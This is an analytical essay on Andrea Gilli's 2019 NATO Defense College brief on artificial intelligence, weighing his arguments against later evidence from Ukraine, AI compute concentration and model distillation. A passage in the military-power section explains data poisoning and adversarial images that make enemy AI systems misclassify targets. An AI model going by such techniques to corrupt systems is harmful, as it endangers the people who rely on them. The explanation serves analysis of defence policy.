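# Andrea Gilli's "Preparing for NATO-mation": the Atlantic Alliance and artificial intelligence

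## The 2019 brief, its author and its setting

Andrea Gilli's *Preparing for "NATO-mation"* (2019) is a short policy paper on what artificial intelligence (AI) means for NATO. Gilli was then a senior researcher at the NATO Defense College in Rome, which published the paper as NDC Policy Brief No. 4. The brief is dated February 2019, and the college announced it on 7 March (NATO Defense College, 2019).

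Gilli argues that NATO should prepare for AI instead of fearing it. He grants that some worry is warranted, but thinks history and logic make three outcomes that many analysts feared at the time less likely than the public debate suggested: a sudden shift of wealth between countries, a sudden change in the military balance, and a diplomatic crisis turning into war by accident. He still wants the Alliance to begin "NATO-mation", his term for preparing itself for the age of intelligent machines, so that it keeps its military superiority and its values and ethical commitments shape the new age.

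The brief hardly discusses interoperability (the ability of different allies' forces and systems to work together) or the Alliance's political cohesion. Gilli mostly writes about NATO as if it were a single actor that either adapts or fails to. He addresses interoperability and cohesion in his later work, and he reused the word "NATO-mation" in a longer study, *NATO-Mation* by Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2020).

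### Who owns the forces and who decides

Twelve states founded NATO in 1949 for their collective defence, and it now has 32 members. It has no military forces of its own, as NATO explains in *Troop contributions*. When the members agree on an operation, military planners list what it requires, and each government decides what people and equipment to send. Governments can also attach restrictions, known as caveats, for instance on when their soldiers may use force. NATO does own some specialised equipment, including AWACS radar aircraft, a ground surveillance system and strategic communications gear. But national governments are likely to have chosen and paid for most of the AI in a NATO operation, each for its own forces.

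NATO makes common decisions by consensus. It holds no votes at any level, from the North Atlantic Council (its main political body) down to the committees below it. Members talk until they reach something all of them can accept, even if some are unenthusiastic. According to Finland Abroad, the website of Finland's diplomatic service, a matter is settled once no member actively opposes it. One determined government can therefore hold up a common policy on AI.

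Gilli seems fairly relaxed about this. In an October interview with Piccioli (2026), published as *Theory of Victory, cosa c'è davvero di nuovo nella strategia Nato*, he said that consensus has worked in the end, despite the criticism one can make of NATO. He accepted that changes of government can change policy, and that the situation would be different if many countries pulled back.

Allied Command Transformation, one of NATO's two strategic commands, is responsible for preparing the alliance for the future. The other, Allied Command Operations, plans and runs military operations. NATO's commands used to divide their work by geography. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the allies reorganised them by function, and Allied Command Transformation opened in June 2003 with its headquarters in the United States. According to its own *The Role of NATO and its Strategic Commands*, it develops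 future capabilities and doctrine, promotes interoperability and sponsors around 20 experiments a year. Gilli calls for a new "transformation process" but doesn't mention this command. He addresses NATO, its constituent bodies, its members and its partners together, and he proposes no budget or timetable.

### What a college brief is worth

General Dwight Eisenhower called for the NATO Defense College in 1951, and its first Senior Course opened in Paris that November (NATO Defense College, *NDC@70*, 2021). The college moved to Rome in the 1960s. Nearly 9,000 people have since graduated from its two long courses, which prepare senior officers, diplomats and civilian officials for leading posts in NATO and at home. The college's task, according to its *Mission*, is to contribute to the "effectiveness and cohesion of the Alliance", chiefly through education, with research in support. Its Research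 Division looks two to five years ahead and tries to give NATO's decision-makers more options and to test new ideas on them.

The Policy Brief series began in 2018. The college describes it as analytical, evidence-based and written for policy-makers in NATO and its member states and for the wider security community. Its stated aim is "constructively assessing" what the Alliance does.

It is safest to read the brief as expert advice from inside the institution, which no government had to approve, rather than as NATO policy. The college's website *Disclaimer* doesn't settle the question, because it deals mostly with how outsiders may reuse NATO material and denies expressing a NATO opinion only on maps and frontiers. But two publications from the college's other series, Lasconjarias and Larsen's *NATO's Response to Hybrid Threats* and a conference report by Becker, Reisinger and colleagues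 (2015), carry a notice that the views are the authors' responsibility and do not necessarily reflect those of the college or of NATO. Under the consensus rule, a NATO policy also needs the assent of every member, and here a single researcher proposes in the first person something that "I call" NATO-mation.

The series had already covered the subjects that Gilli passes over. Its first issue, by Thierry Tardy, was about the Alliance's cohesion. On 10 December 2018 the college announced Policy Brief 6-18, Martin Dufour's *Will artificial intelligence challenge NATO interoperability?*, in a *New RD Publication* notice that quoted the brief's opening (NATO Defense College, 2018). Dufour worried that if some allies adopted AI and others did not, their forces might find it harder to fight together. Gilli may have seen no need to cover the same subjects again two months later. His brief was only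 part of what the college was publishing on AI at the time.

The wider literature was thin. More than a year later, *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, still described AI's challenges to multinational operations and decision-making as ones that scholars and policymakers had "yet to explore", though this perhaps slightly undervalues Dufour's work.

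### Andrea Gilli and the 2018 workshop

Before turning to AI, Gilli studied weapons and the states and companies that make them. He received his doctorate in 2014 from the European University Institute, near Florence. In his thesis, on technological change and European armaments cooperation, he tried to explain alliances in the European defence industry. It won a prize from the European Defence Agency and the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank, for the best dissertation on European defence, security and strategy. From 2014 to 2016 he advised the board of Leonardo, the Italian defence company. He then held post-doctoral fellowships at Stanford and later Harvard, and in 2017 he spent a few weeks on a strategy study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that makes long-range comparisons of military power. He joined the college in October 2018, and the brief came out in his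 fifth month there.

His research since then has covered similar themes. His University of St Andrews profile lists work on NATO, guerrilla firepower and how warming oceans affect the hunt for submarines. It also lists the data appendix to *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, a 2022 article he wrote with four colleagues. In much of the 2019 brief, he is similarly cautious about AI's effect on war.

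Gilli now teaches strategic studies at St Andrews, in Scotland, and was still there when Piccioli interviewed him in October 2026. The NATO Defense College's profile *Andrea Gilli* also lists him as a non-resident fellow of the college, a senior adviser to the office of Italy's undersecretary of defence, and an expert mentor at DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence innovation. Bocconi University's *Andrea Gilli* adds a non-resident fellowship in Milan. The biographies differ on his academic title and on whether he still works with DIANA. The NATO Defense College Foundation's undated *Andrea Gilli* describes him as a professor and includes DIANA in his past work. The college and Bocconi list him as a lecturer and a current mentor, as does *Andrea Gilli* from IAI, the Italian institute of international affairs, which is recent enough to include a book of July 2026.

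A 2018 workshop titled "Future of Warfare: Artificial Intelligence" was a forerunner of the brief. Gilli says it was meant to generate ideas for a possible NATO AI strategy. He reports that roboticists, economists, historians, international lawyers and practitioners took part, and that the European Commission and Allied Command Transformation were among those that asked to attend. He adds that NATO headquarters started work on an AI strategy a few months later. He doesn't say outright that the workshop contributed to that work, and the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

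This was probably the conference that the college held on 10 December 2018, although the NATO Defense College's *The Future of Warfare and Autonomous Systems* (2018) gives it a different title. More than 25 speakers and guests attended. Tardy, who directed the Research Division, opened the day, and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology gave the keynote. The panels covered military operations, capability development, and the diplomatic, legal and ethical questions that autonomous systems raise. Speakers also discussed people's biases in dealing with machines, and whether armed forces should change how they recruit and train. The college's account of the day and Gilli's analysis both begin with the same three forces: faster processors, better software and a rapidly growing quantity of digital data.

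### The three trends, and what Gilli means by AI

Gilli expects the next few years to add more computing power than all of human history before them. This amounts to saying only that computing power will keep growing exponentially, since any steady doubling has this property. If the capacity that industry adds doubles each period, from 1 unit to 2, then 4, then 8, the next period adds 16, which is more than the 15 units of all earlier periods together.

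The software trend is based on deep neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between the units until the network gives good answers. Gilli gives no figures here. He repeats the Silicon Valley slogan that software is "eating the world" and adds that software is now redesigning the world too.

Gilli writes that electronic content has been doubling every 24 months, to the point that 90 per cent of existing digital data is less than two years old. These figures are inconsistent. If the stock of data doubles in two years, only half of it is less than two years old; for the share to reach 90 per cent, the stock would have to grow tenfold in that time. The error matters little to his argument, which depends only on data growing very fast.

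He then connects the trends in a single sentence that also defines his terms. "Big data" is the growing mass of digital content. "Machine learning" refers to the increasingly sophisticated algorithms that exploit this content and gain a kind of experience from it, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. "Artificial intelligence" is the result, machines that carry out human-like activities. With photographs from a surveillance drone, for example, the archive of images is the data, the program that learns from thousands of examples what a truck looks like is doing machine learning, and a system that picks out trucks in new footage without help is AI in Gilli's sense.

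Berger (2021), in *The Alliance in the loop*, a paper for the college's sister foundation, similarly defines AI as the ability of machines to imitate human problem-solving and decision-making on specific tasks with some autonomy. He calls high-speed processing, algorithms and data the "AI triad". Like Berger, Gilli refers to particular tasks. He remarks that machines are much better than people at "some tasks", and nothing in his brief depends on a machine that could do most tasks.

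Falling costs make all this a question for NATO. Gilli reasons that as software becomes more accurate, intelligent machines become cheaper to adopt, so they spread across borders and industries until they reach defence. His civilian example is online shopping that turns into online "shipping-only", where the seller's software predicts customers' needs accurately enough for the seller to send goods before customers order them.

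AI has advanced considerably since 2019. By late 2026, a single leading system can write software, draft documents and work through long assignments with little supervision. NATO staff have an AI assistant called AIDA, and NATO's Allied Command Transformation foresees that each staff officer could one day have a team of AI agents to do research, prepare briefings and coordinate feedback.

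## Gilli's case that fears about AI are overstated

Gilli calls the feared shift of wealth between countries a "geo-economic transition". The fear about the military balance is that AI, as a dual-use technology with both civilian and military uses, might spread fast, weaken deterrence and make war more likely. Those who fear an accidental war think that algorithms, which lack human judgement and experience, would misread an adversary in a crisis. Gilli accepts that technological change has sometimes had such effects. People have also long told stories about artificial creatures that turn on them, from the Golem of Jewish tradition to *The Terminator*.

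Gilli argues that AI won't suddenly put one country far ahead of the others in wealth or military power. If AI is hard to put to use, its effects will come slowly and other countries will have time to respond. If it is easy, almost everyone will soon have it.

### Wealth

Gilli sees AI as a continuation of industry's two-century replacement of labour with capital. Early machines replaced muscle, animals, wind and water as sources of energy, and today's machines increasingly take over mental work. He argues that AI will shift economic power around the world quickly only if it changes the sources of wealth fast and, at the same time, only some countries can adopt it.

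Steam engines and computers transformed the economy slowly. The steam engine took about 100 years to have its full effect. Computers arrived in the early 1950s but did little to raise measured productivity until the mid-1990s. New technologies often take time because they depend on improvements in other technologies, new infrastructure, and changes in people's habits. If AI turns out to be like steam or the computer, Gilli expects enormous economic effects but little risk of a rapid transition.

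He concedes that electricity and the fuel engine worked much faster. But he says a technology with massive and immediate effects must also become available very quickly, so countries run little risk of lagging behind. He doesn't explain why, but his reasoning is presumably that a technology can transform an economy quickly only if firms can adopt it without years of preparation, and what is easy for firms in one country should be fairly easy for firms elsewhere.

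He therefore warns that early investors may end up subsidising their rivals. If a government spends ten years and a great deal of money developing machine translation software, companies in rival countries can then buy it or copy the method for much less than the research cost. Gilli limits this warning to technologies that spread rapidly, and says only that heavy investment in them "can, paradoxically, prove counterproductive".

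Some countries may still fall behind if their societies resist a technology for cultural reasons or their armed forces fail to grasp what it means for strategy. Gilli attributes such failures to the adopters much more than to the technology.

### Military power

People often fear both that AI will let militarily weak actors catch up with strong ones and that it will let somebody leap ahead. Gilli replies that these fears contradict each other. AI is a general-purpose technology, usable across most of an economy. If armed forces can also exploit it easily in battle, a country that gains an advantage from it will soon lose that advantage, because its competitors will copy the system or find a way to counter it. This reasoning still allows for a brief advantage.

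He doubts, though, that AI will be easy to exploit in battle. Winning takes tactical skill and operational competence as well as equipment, and he sees no reason for this to change, because each side in a war tries to defeat whatever the other uses. Capable hardware is never enough and is sometimes unnecessary. Commercial technology is especially vulnerable because it wasn't designed for combat, and even basic counter-measures can defeat it. Gilli and his frequent co-author Mauro Gilli of ETH Zurich had earlier made this point about drones in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), writing that rifle shots and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of the day.

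New military technologies also tend to be worse than old ones in some important respect. Gilli's example is the French navy, which tried in the mid-19th century to offset Britain's superiority at sea with three inventions. Steam engines freed ships from the wind, but steamships had limited endurance. Iron hulls could not stay afloat when hit. Explosive shells had a shorter range than solid shot. All three eventually transformed naval warfare, but Gilli reckons this took almost a century.

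He expects AI to have similar troubles, mainly because small software errors can be disastrous. A mistake in processing data could send a submarine below its maximum depth or an aircraft above its ceiling. Software was already the main source of delays and cost overruns in weapons procurement. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) gave 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, which has about 5.6 million lines of code on board, would contain some 33,000 defects. Autonomous aircraft need even larger and more complex software.

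An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Gilli writes that generative adversarial networks will increasingly allow actors to feed compromised data into enemy systems. Such a network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One, the generator, produces fakes, such as pictures of tanks. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and fake pictures and tries to tell them apart. Training adjusts the discriminator to detect more fakes and the generator to make fakes that are harder to detect, until the pictures become very convincing. Most applications have been in images and video, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*.

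In data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker slips corrupted examples into a system's training data so that it learns something false. If enough of the training pictures show missile launchers labelled as civilian lorries, the finished system may ignore missile launchers. Attackers can also use a doctored image to deceive a finished system. Gilli's phrase seems to cover both kinds of attack. A generative adversarial network can supply the fakes, but the attacker still has to get them into the enemy's data, and can poison data without any such network. Gilli therefore slightly overstates the role of these networks, but his broader point, that AI gives an enemy new things to attack, doesn't depend on them.

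Gilli concludes that competent armed forces will deploy intelligent machines only as fast as they can deal with these problems. That takes time, money, skilled people and institutional support, so he thinks claims that countries can quickly turn AI into military power are exaggerated.

### Why copying weapons has become harder

The brief covers this argument in only a few paragraphs. Gilli and Gilli (2019) had developed it much more fully in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, published in *International Security* on 15 February 2019, about three weeks before the college announced the brief. They asked whether rising powers can easily copy the most advanced American weapons. Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that they can. On this view, a latecomer has an "advantage of backwardness" because it can use other countries' research without paying for it and avoid their mistakes,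 and globalisation and cyber espionage should make copying easier still.

The article's thesis is that weapons have become so complex that imitators have lost most of their advantage. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and each new component can interfere with the others. Imitators therefore need a very advanced industrial base of their own before they can use what they copy or steal. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Imitators also lack tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through experience and cannot fully write down. Even the country that invented something can lose this knowledge. When the United States needed to remake a material for its nuclear warheads, few records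 of the process survived and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the method took ten years and more than $90 million. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the thesis in the same journal that autumn, in *Correspondence* (2019).

Gilli and Gilli tested it on two cases. In 1906 Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose big guns made all existing battleships obsolete. Germany had been building warships for only slightly more than a decade, and Admiral Tirpitz, who led its navy, had obstructed research on turbines. Yet Germany matched the new ship within three to five years. Its civilian industry helped a good deal, since Krupp's expertise in steel and the chemical industry's in explosives carried over to warships. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets shot about equally well, with 2.45 per cent of British shots and 2.3 per cent of German shots hitting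 their targets.

China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more help. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. It obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Russian experts taught its workers to assemble Su-27 fighters. But the Gillis judge that when China's J-20 entered service in 2017, it was still inferior to the American F-22 because parts of its body were too visible to radar and its engines were too weak. China had spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, but an engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015.

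The savings from copying were modest too. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against about $143 million for an F-22, and put China's cost advantage at 14 to 20 per cent. Their own figures give 16 to 30 per cent, which weakens the point somewhat. The F-22 itself is a better example. The United States stopped making it in 2011, and a study commissioned six years later found that restarting production would cost $10 billion.

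The comparison is a fairly hard test of the thesis, because China had nearly every advantage that is supposed to make copying easy and still took much longer than Germany. Because the J-20 is secret, the evidence on it is patchier than the evidence on the battleships. The Gillis had little information on its radar or on how it combines data from its sensors, so they judged these partly from reported problems with its flight-control software. They claim only that China cannot catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, not that it will fail to catch up.

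In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of *The Diplomat* in March 2019, Andrea Gilli said that engineers, defence managers and military staff had largely agreed with the article, while political scientists had objected. Mauro Gilli added that the usual objection was that a country with enough political will would find a way. He answered that some production techniques take a very long time to master, however much a government wants them.

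These cases may be a limited guide to AI, because both are about large machines and an algorithm is easier to copy than a jet engine. But an armed force that wants to use an algorithm in a weapon still has to make it work with everything else on board. Gilli and Gilli expect this to require massive investment and much trial and error. They also expect autonomy to make weapons even more complex and so harder to imitate. They leave open whether AI and related technologies will change production so deeply that imitation works differently too.

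Together, the article and the brief make a stronger case than the brief alone. AI software may spread quickly while the ability to build it into good weapons spreads slowly. If so, the countries that already make the best weapons would keep their lead for some time, and in 2019 most of those countries were in NATO.

### Escalation and the drone example

Gilli takes the fear of accidental war more seriously, calling it "worthy of the highest ethical considerations and political attention". He first points out that automation in war is old. Torpedoes in the late 19th century kept their own depth and corrected their own course, naval guns in the early 20th century used mechanical calculators to hit distant targets, and military aircraft have long depended on computers for calculations beyond a pilot's abilities. But none of these machines had to judge what an enemy intended, so his reassurance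 depends mostly on another argument, about what economists call complements.

Complements are the other things a technology needs to be useful. When a technology makes a task cheaper, people do more of it, and demand for the complements rises. Drones made it much cheaper to watch distant places on live video. Armed forces then needed far more bandwidth to carry the video and far more analysts to watch it, and they can run short of both even if the drones are cheap.

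Drones need many people to support them. The US Air Force counts its drone operations in patrols, in which aircraft take turns so that one is overhead almost around the clock. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Looking for 65 in 2013*, General Norton Schwartz, then the head of the service, put the number of people behind each patrol at about 170, including operators, maintainers and intelligence analysts. The larger Global Hawk, which flies higher and collects much more information, needed around 260, about 160 of them imagery analysts, according to an Air Force spokesman in the magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. The U.S. Air Force's *ACC commander addresses RPA health to Senate Armed Services Committee* gives a later total of almost 8,000 airmen for 60 daily patrols by the smaller Predator and Reaper drones, or about 130 per patrol.

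Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, give a higher figure of 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground for a single high-end drone. They may be counting more of the support network than the Air Force does. Even the lowest of these figures is large for uncrewed aircraft. "There's nothing unmanned about them," the retired general David Deptula said in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012).

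Bandwidth was just as much of a constraint. A single Global Hawk needed 500 megabits per second, five times what the entire US military had used in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Congressional Research Service. Satellites had to carry much of this data, and in 2016 Gilli and Gilli reported that the United States could fly no more than two Global Hawks at once over regions such as Central Asia and the Middle East. The shortage of skilled people lasted longer. In 2020 the Air Force still had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its own targets, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a GAO audit for Congress.

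These constraints explain why Gilli had long distinguished between owning drones and being able to fight with them. The two Gillis wrote in The Diplomat that counting a country's drones without looking at the infrastructure behind them is like counting its trains in the early 20th century without looking at its railways. They pointed out that Iraq's first drone strike had killed Iraqi soldiers by mistake. In a longer study, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving onto a target.

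Gilli expects the shortages to get worse, even though software can sort images and a more autonomous aircraft can process data on board. The Pentagon had told Congress that greater autonomy would save bandwidth, but the Congressional Research Service was unsure, because most of the demand came from the data that the sensors sent back, and the Global Hawk was already fairly autonomous. Gilli writes that the more disruptive AI proves, the more acute the problem of complements will be. He told Gady that analysis matters more when information is plentiful, and that the human brain would therefore be a key technology of the future.

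Gilli argues that algorithms misreading signals could pull countries into an accidental war only if those countries had autonomous systems that worked in battle, withstood most counter-measures and had all the complements they needed. He thinks these conditions are extremely hard to meet, and that without them AI can deliver very little in battle. He still calls the worry reasonable, and his argument becomes less reassuring as armed forces come closer to meeting the conditions.

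### Putin and the arms race

In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Many people took this as a sign that an AI arms race had begun. Gilli, who compares the speech to *The Lord of the Rings*, offers two other readings.

Gilli suggests that Putin may have been bluffing. Russia lacked the technological base to compete in AI, so the speech "could have been intended" to cause panic and slow NATO down. Gilli offers no evidence about Putin's motives and doesn't explain how panic would have that effect. Perhaps frightened governments would waste money on the wrong projects, or hold back from a technology they had come to see as dangerous.

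If Putin meant what he said, Russia's defence ministry might move money from nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and submarines to AI, which Gilli describes as "so far unproven, unreliable and combat-ineffective". He writes that NATO should not oppose such a choice and should probably encourage it.

On either reading, he sees no reason for NATO to fear an arms race. His advice on Russian spending made sense only while AI added little to a weapon's value in battle. That was a judgement about the technology as it stood in early 2019.

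## The case against his reassurance, and the evidence since 2019

Since 2019, AI has become far more capable and Russia has launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so there is now much more evidence on Gilli's argument than he had then. Most of the objections come from people working on the same questions, and few of them mention the brief.

### Can AI act fast and stay in few hands?

Gilli's reassurance about wealth depends on the claim that a technology with fast effects must soon be available to nearly everyone. This is plausible for using AI but less so for building it. A firm can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a company that wants to build a leading model needs a vast number of specialised chips, data centres, a lot of electricity and engineers who are very scarce. AI could therefore change economies quickly while a few companies in one or two countries own the models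 that everyone else depends on.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, raised this possibility a year before the brief. Training an advanced algorithm takes far more computing power than running the finished one. If only the wealthiest companies and countries can afford training, he wrote, AI could help "the rich get richer" in military power. Gilli's point about complements leads to the same worry. If AI needs chips and engineers as drones need bandwidth and analysts, countries that already have the chips and engineers will benefit first. Gilli uses complements only to argue that AI will be hard to exploit, and doesn't consider how unevenly countries possess them.

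Computing power is concentrated. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that about 75 per cent of the capacity in their dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers. Ukraine has stronger military reasons to build AI than almost any other country, yet it lacked both computing power and people with AI experience, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

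The owners can also change their minds about who may use their models. Erskine and Miller (2026) recount in *Computer says, "war"* that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, while keeping one on weapons, and that in February 2025 Google removed its promise not to design AI for weapons. Both companies became more willing to work with armed forces, but a company could just as easily become less willing.

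Gilli can reply that leads in AI have been short. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot good enough for some Americans to lament that the race was lost. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* attributes the shock to a belief that a clever algorithm had made up for a lack of computing power, and argues that this belief was wrong because American models kept improving through scale. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* argues that the United States shouldn't count on staying ahead of Chinese models and should concentrate on getting AI into wide use. Both articles may be right, since in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still behind the best American ones, but only by some months.

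Part of the reason may be distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them from scratch.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026), but two people familiar with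 Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the accusations are right, American companies have done roughly what Gilli warned of and paid for research that makes their rivals' progress cheaper. But that doesn't quite make their investment counterproductive, because a leader whose model is distilled loses only part of its advantage. Distillation works only while there is a stronger model to learn from, so a company that relies on it will tend to stay behind. That company also still needs chips to train and run its own model.

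China is also an easy case for Gilli. It has the world's second-largest economy and a large AI industry, so its success in following the United States is weak evidence of what Portugal or Romania could do. The evidence is fairly good that no single country can keep the best AI to itself, but much weaker against the possibility that two countries will own most of it and everyone else, including most of NATO, will be their customers. One test will be whether China's lag grows if American companies manage to block distillation. A better test of Gilli's claim about wealth is whether productivity rises as fast in countries that rent their AI as in those that own it, but this will probably take years to show up in the statistics.

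### Does military AI spread quickly, and does a brief lead matter?

Horowitz compared two possible futures for military AI without choosing between them. In one, the AI that armed forces need is close to what companies already make for civilian customers. It spreads quickly because companies sell abroad, competitors copy whatever is profitable and researchers publish their methods. Google, for instance, opened its TensorFlow AI software to the public in 2015. Horowitz thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or at least fast followers. Because no country could stay ahead in quality for long, armed forces might compete in numbers instead.

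In the other future, the most important military AI, such as an algorithm that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, has no civilian counterpart. Even image recognition, which has civilian uses, may need extra protection against jamming, hacking and false signals before an army can rely on it. Such systems would be hard to copy, and countries like the United States, China and Russia would be the main competitors.

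Gilli finds a slow spread of AI as reassuring as a fast one, since it gives everyone time to respond. Horowitz concludes nearly the opposite, because whoever first masters a technology that spreads slowly keeps the lead for longer. Gilli's argument is reassuring for NATO mainly if its members master AI first.

A lead can also matter without lasting long. Gilli claims only that no country would gain a "significantly enduring" advantage from an easily exploited technology. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had worked out how to use them together, and France fell in about six weeks.

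Horowitz's other main example is the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it in 1918, but the Royal Navy was so attached to its battleships that it saw the carrier's planes mostly as spotters for their guns. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. Gilli can accept this example, since he too blames such failures on the adopters. It is still uncomfortable for NATO. Horowitz thinks the leading military power is most at risk of such failures because its officers see little reason to change what has worked.

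Horowitz also expects pressure to race in both futures. A government can't measure a rival's progress in AI as easily as it can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier, so it may assume the worst. Gilli's advice not to worry about an arms race doesn't deal with this problem.

Horowitz and the two Gillis agreed on much. Horowitz's 2018 article cites their study of stealth fighters, then forthcoming, and extends it to AI, arguing that the difficulty of fitting algorithms into weapons might deter many armed forces from investing heavily. But he called stealth an outlier, uniquely hard to copy among the military technologies of the past few hundred years, and thought military AI might prove easier to imitate. Horowitz and Pasandideh responded to the published study in the 2019 exchange by Horowitz and colleagues. How easily military AI spreads depends largely on whether its algorithms are more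 like stealth fighters or 19th-century railways, which armies could use everywhere because merchants had already paid for them.

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far, although its drones still rely mostly on human judgement. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale. Both wanted drones that could finish an attack after jamming had cut the link to the operator. The operator picks a target, and machine-vision software on the drone stores an image of the target and steers towards it. The results were poor. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", and that the cameras on small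 attack drones couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away.

Both armies turned instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Wire-guided weapons are decades old. An immature technology lost out to a simple one, and a shortage of complements slowed everything down, much as Gilli would have predicted. The episode gives some idea of how long a "brief" lead can last. Russia began causing serious trouble with fibre-optic drones in mid-2024, and about a year later Ukraine was still racing to catch up with Russian production, even though the technology was simple and the Ukrainians knew what they were facing.

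More recent evidence fits Gilli's reassurance less well. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel but inflict more than 80 per cent of enemy casualties. Ukraine reportedly made and used 4 million drones in 2025, and Russia has recently sent almost 1,000 long-range drones in a night. Zagorodnyuk was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, so he has an interest in the world taking Ukrainian methods seriously, but the numbers would still be large if they were somewhat overstated.

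He argues that this is a true revolution, meaning that new technology has made established ways of fighting unreliable. Western armies expect to move freely on the ground once their aircraft control the sky. In Ukraine, control of the higher airspace doesn't stop drones flying tens or hundreds of metres above the ground, which find and strike large formations before they can assemble. Russian attackers now often advance in groups of a few soldiers.

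Zagorodnyuk is cautious about AI itself and calls fully autonomous weapons "still immature". Software seems to matter more behind the front. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers into one picture. This can cut the time between sighting a target and striking it to minutes or even seconds. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an AI program linked to Delta helps find targets in drone video.

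Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, deny that any of this amounts to a revolution, although they had treated drones as one in 2025. They compare drones to medieval knights, who they argue dominated European battlefields because the Roman state that had trained disciplined infantry was gone. Once the Swiss trained good infantry again, the knights lost their advantage. In their account, the front in Ukraine stopped moving after Russia failed to coordinate its tanks, infantry and aircraft in 2022, and drones are effective against troops who stay in one place. They argue that an army moving fast under its own air cover would drive drone operators from their positions, leaving drones dangerous but no longer decisive.

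Zagorodnyuk rejects the idea that drones are only a "poor man's airpower". Iran has since used them against American forces and the infrastructure of American allies, and the defenders often had to fire much more expensive weapons to stop them. When 19 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO members also spent far more on intercepting them than the drones had cost. These cases pitted drones against air defences, so they are weak evidence on whether small drones could stop a competent army on the ground. Salinas and LeVay point out that no two large forces equipped with drones have yet met on the move, before either had dug in. Only such a battle is likely to resolve the dispute.

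On balance, Gilli was right that neither side would keep a permanent advantage, and AI has been slower to matter at the front than many people feared. But cheap drones spread faster and mattered more than the two Gillis' 2016 articles implied. The next step could also be quicker than the history of steam warships suggests. If software eventually lets drones work reliably without an operator, Russia and Ukraine will be able to install it in the drones they already mass-produce.

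### Does escalation require autonomous weapons that work?

Gilli thought algorithms could drag countries into war only if those countries had autonomous systems that worked in battle. But once a government deploys an unreliable system, it can cause an accident at least as easily as a reliable one, and governments under pressure deploy systems before they are ready. In May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 experimental swarm drones a day, in test groups of two to six. According to the Institute for the Study of War, these drones reportedly select their own targets and can strike without anyone's approval. This is a case of a state testing autonomous weapons in combat, though not of accidental escalation, since Russia was already at war.

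Gilli would presumably answer that competent armed forces are more careful. That may be true of NATO's members, but they cannot control how careful their adversaries are.

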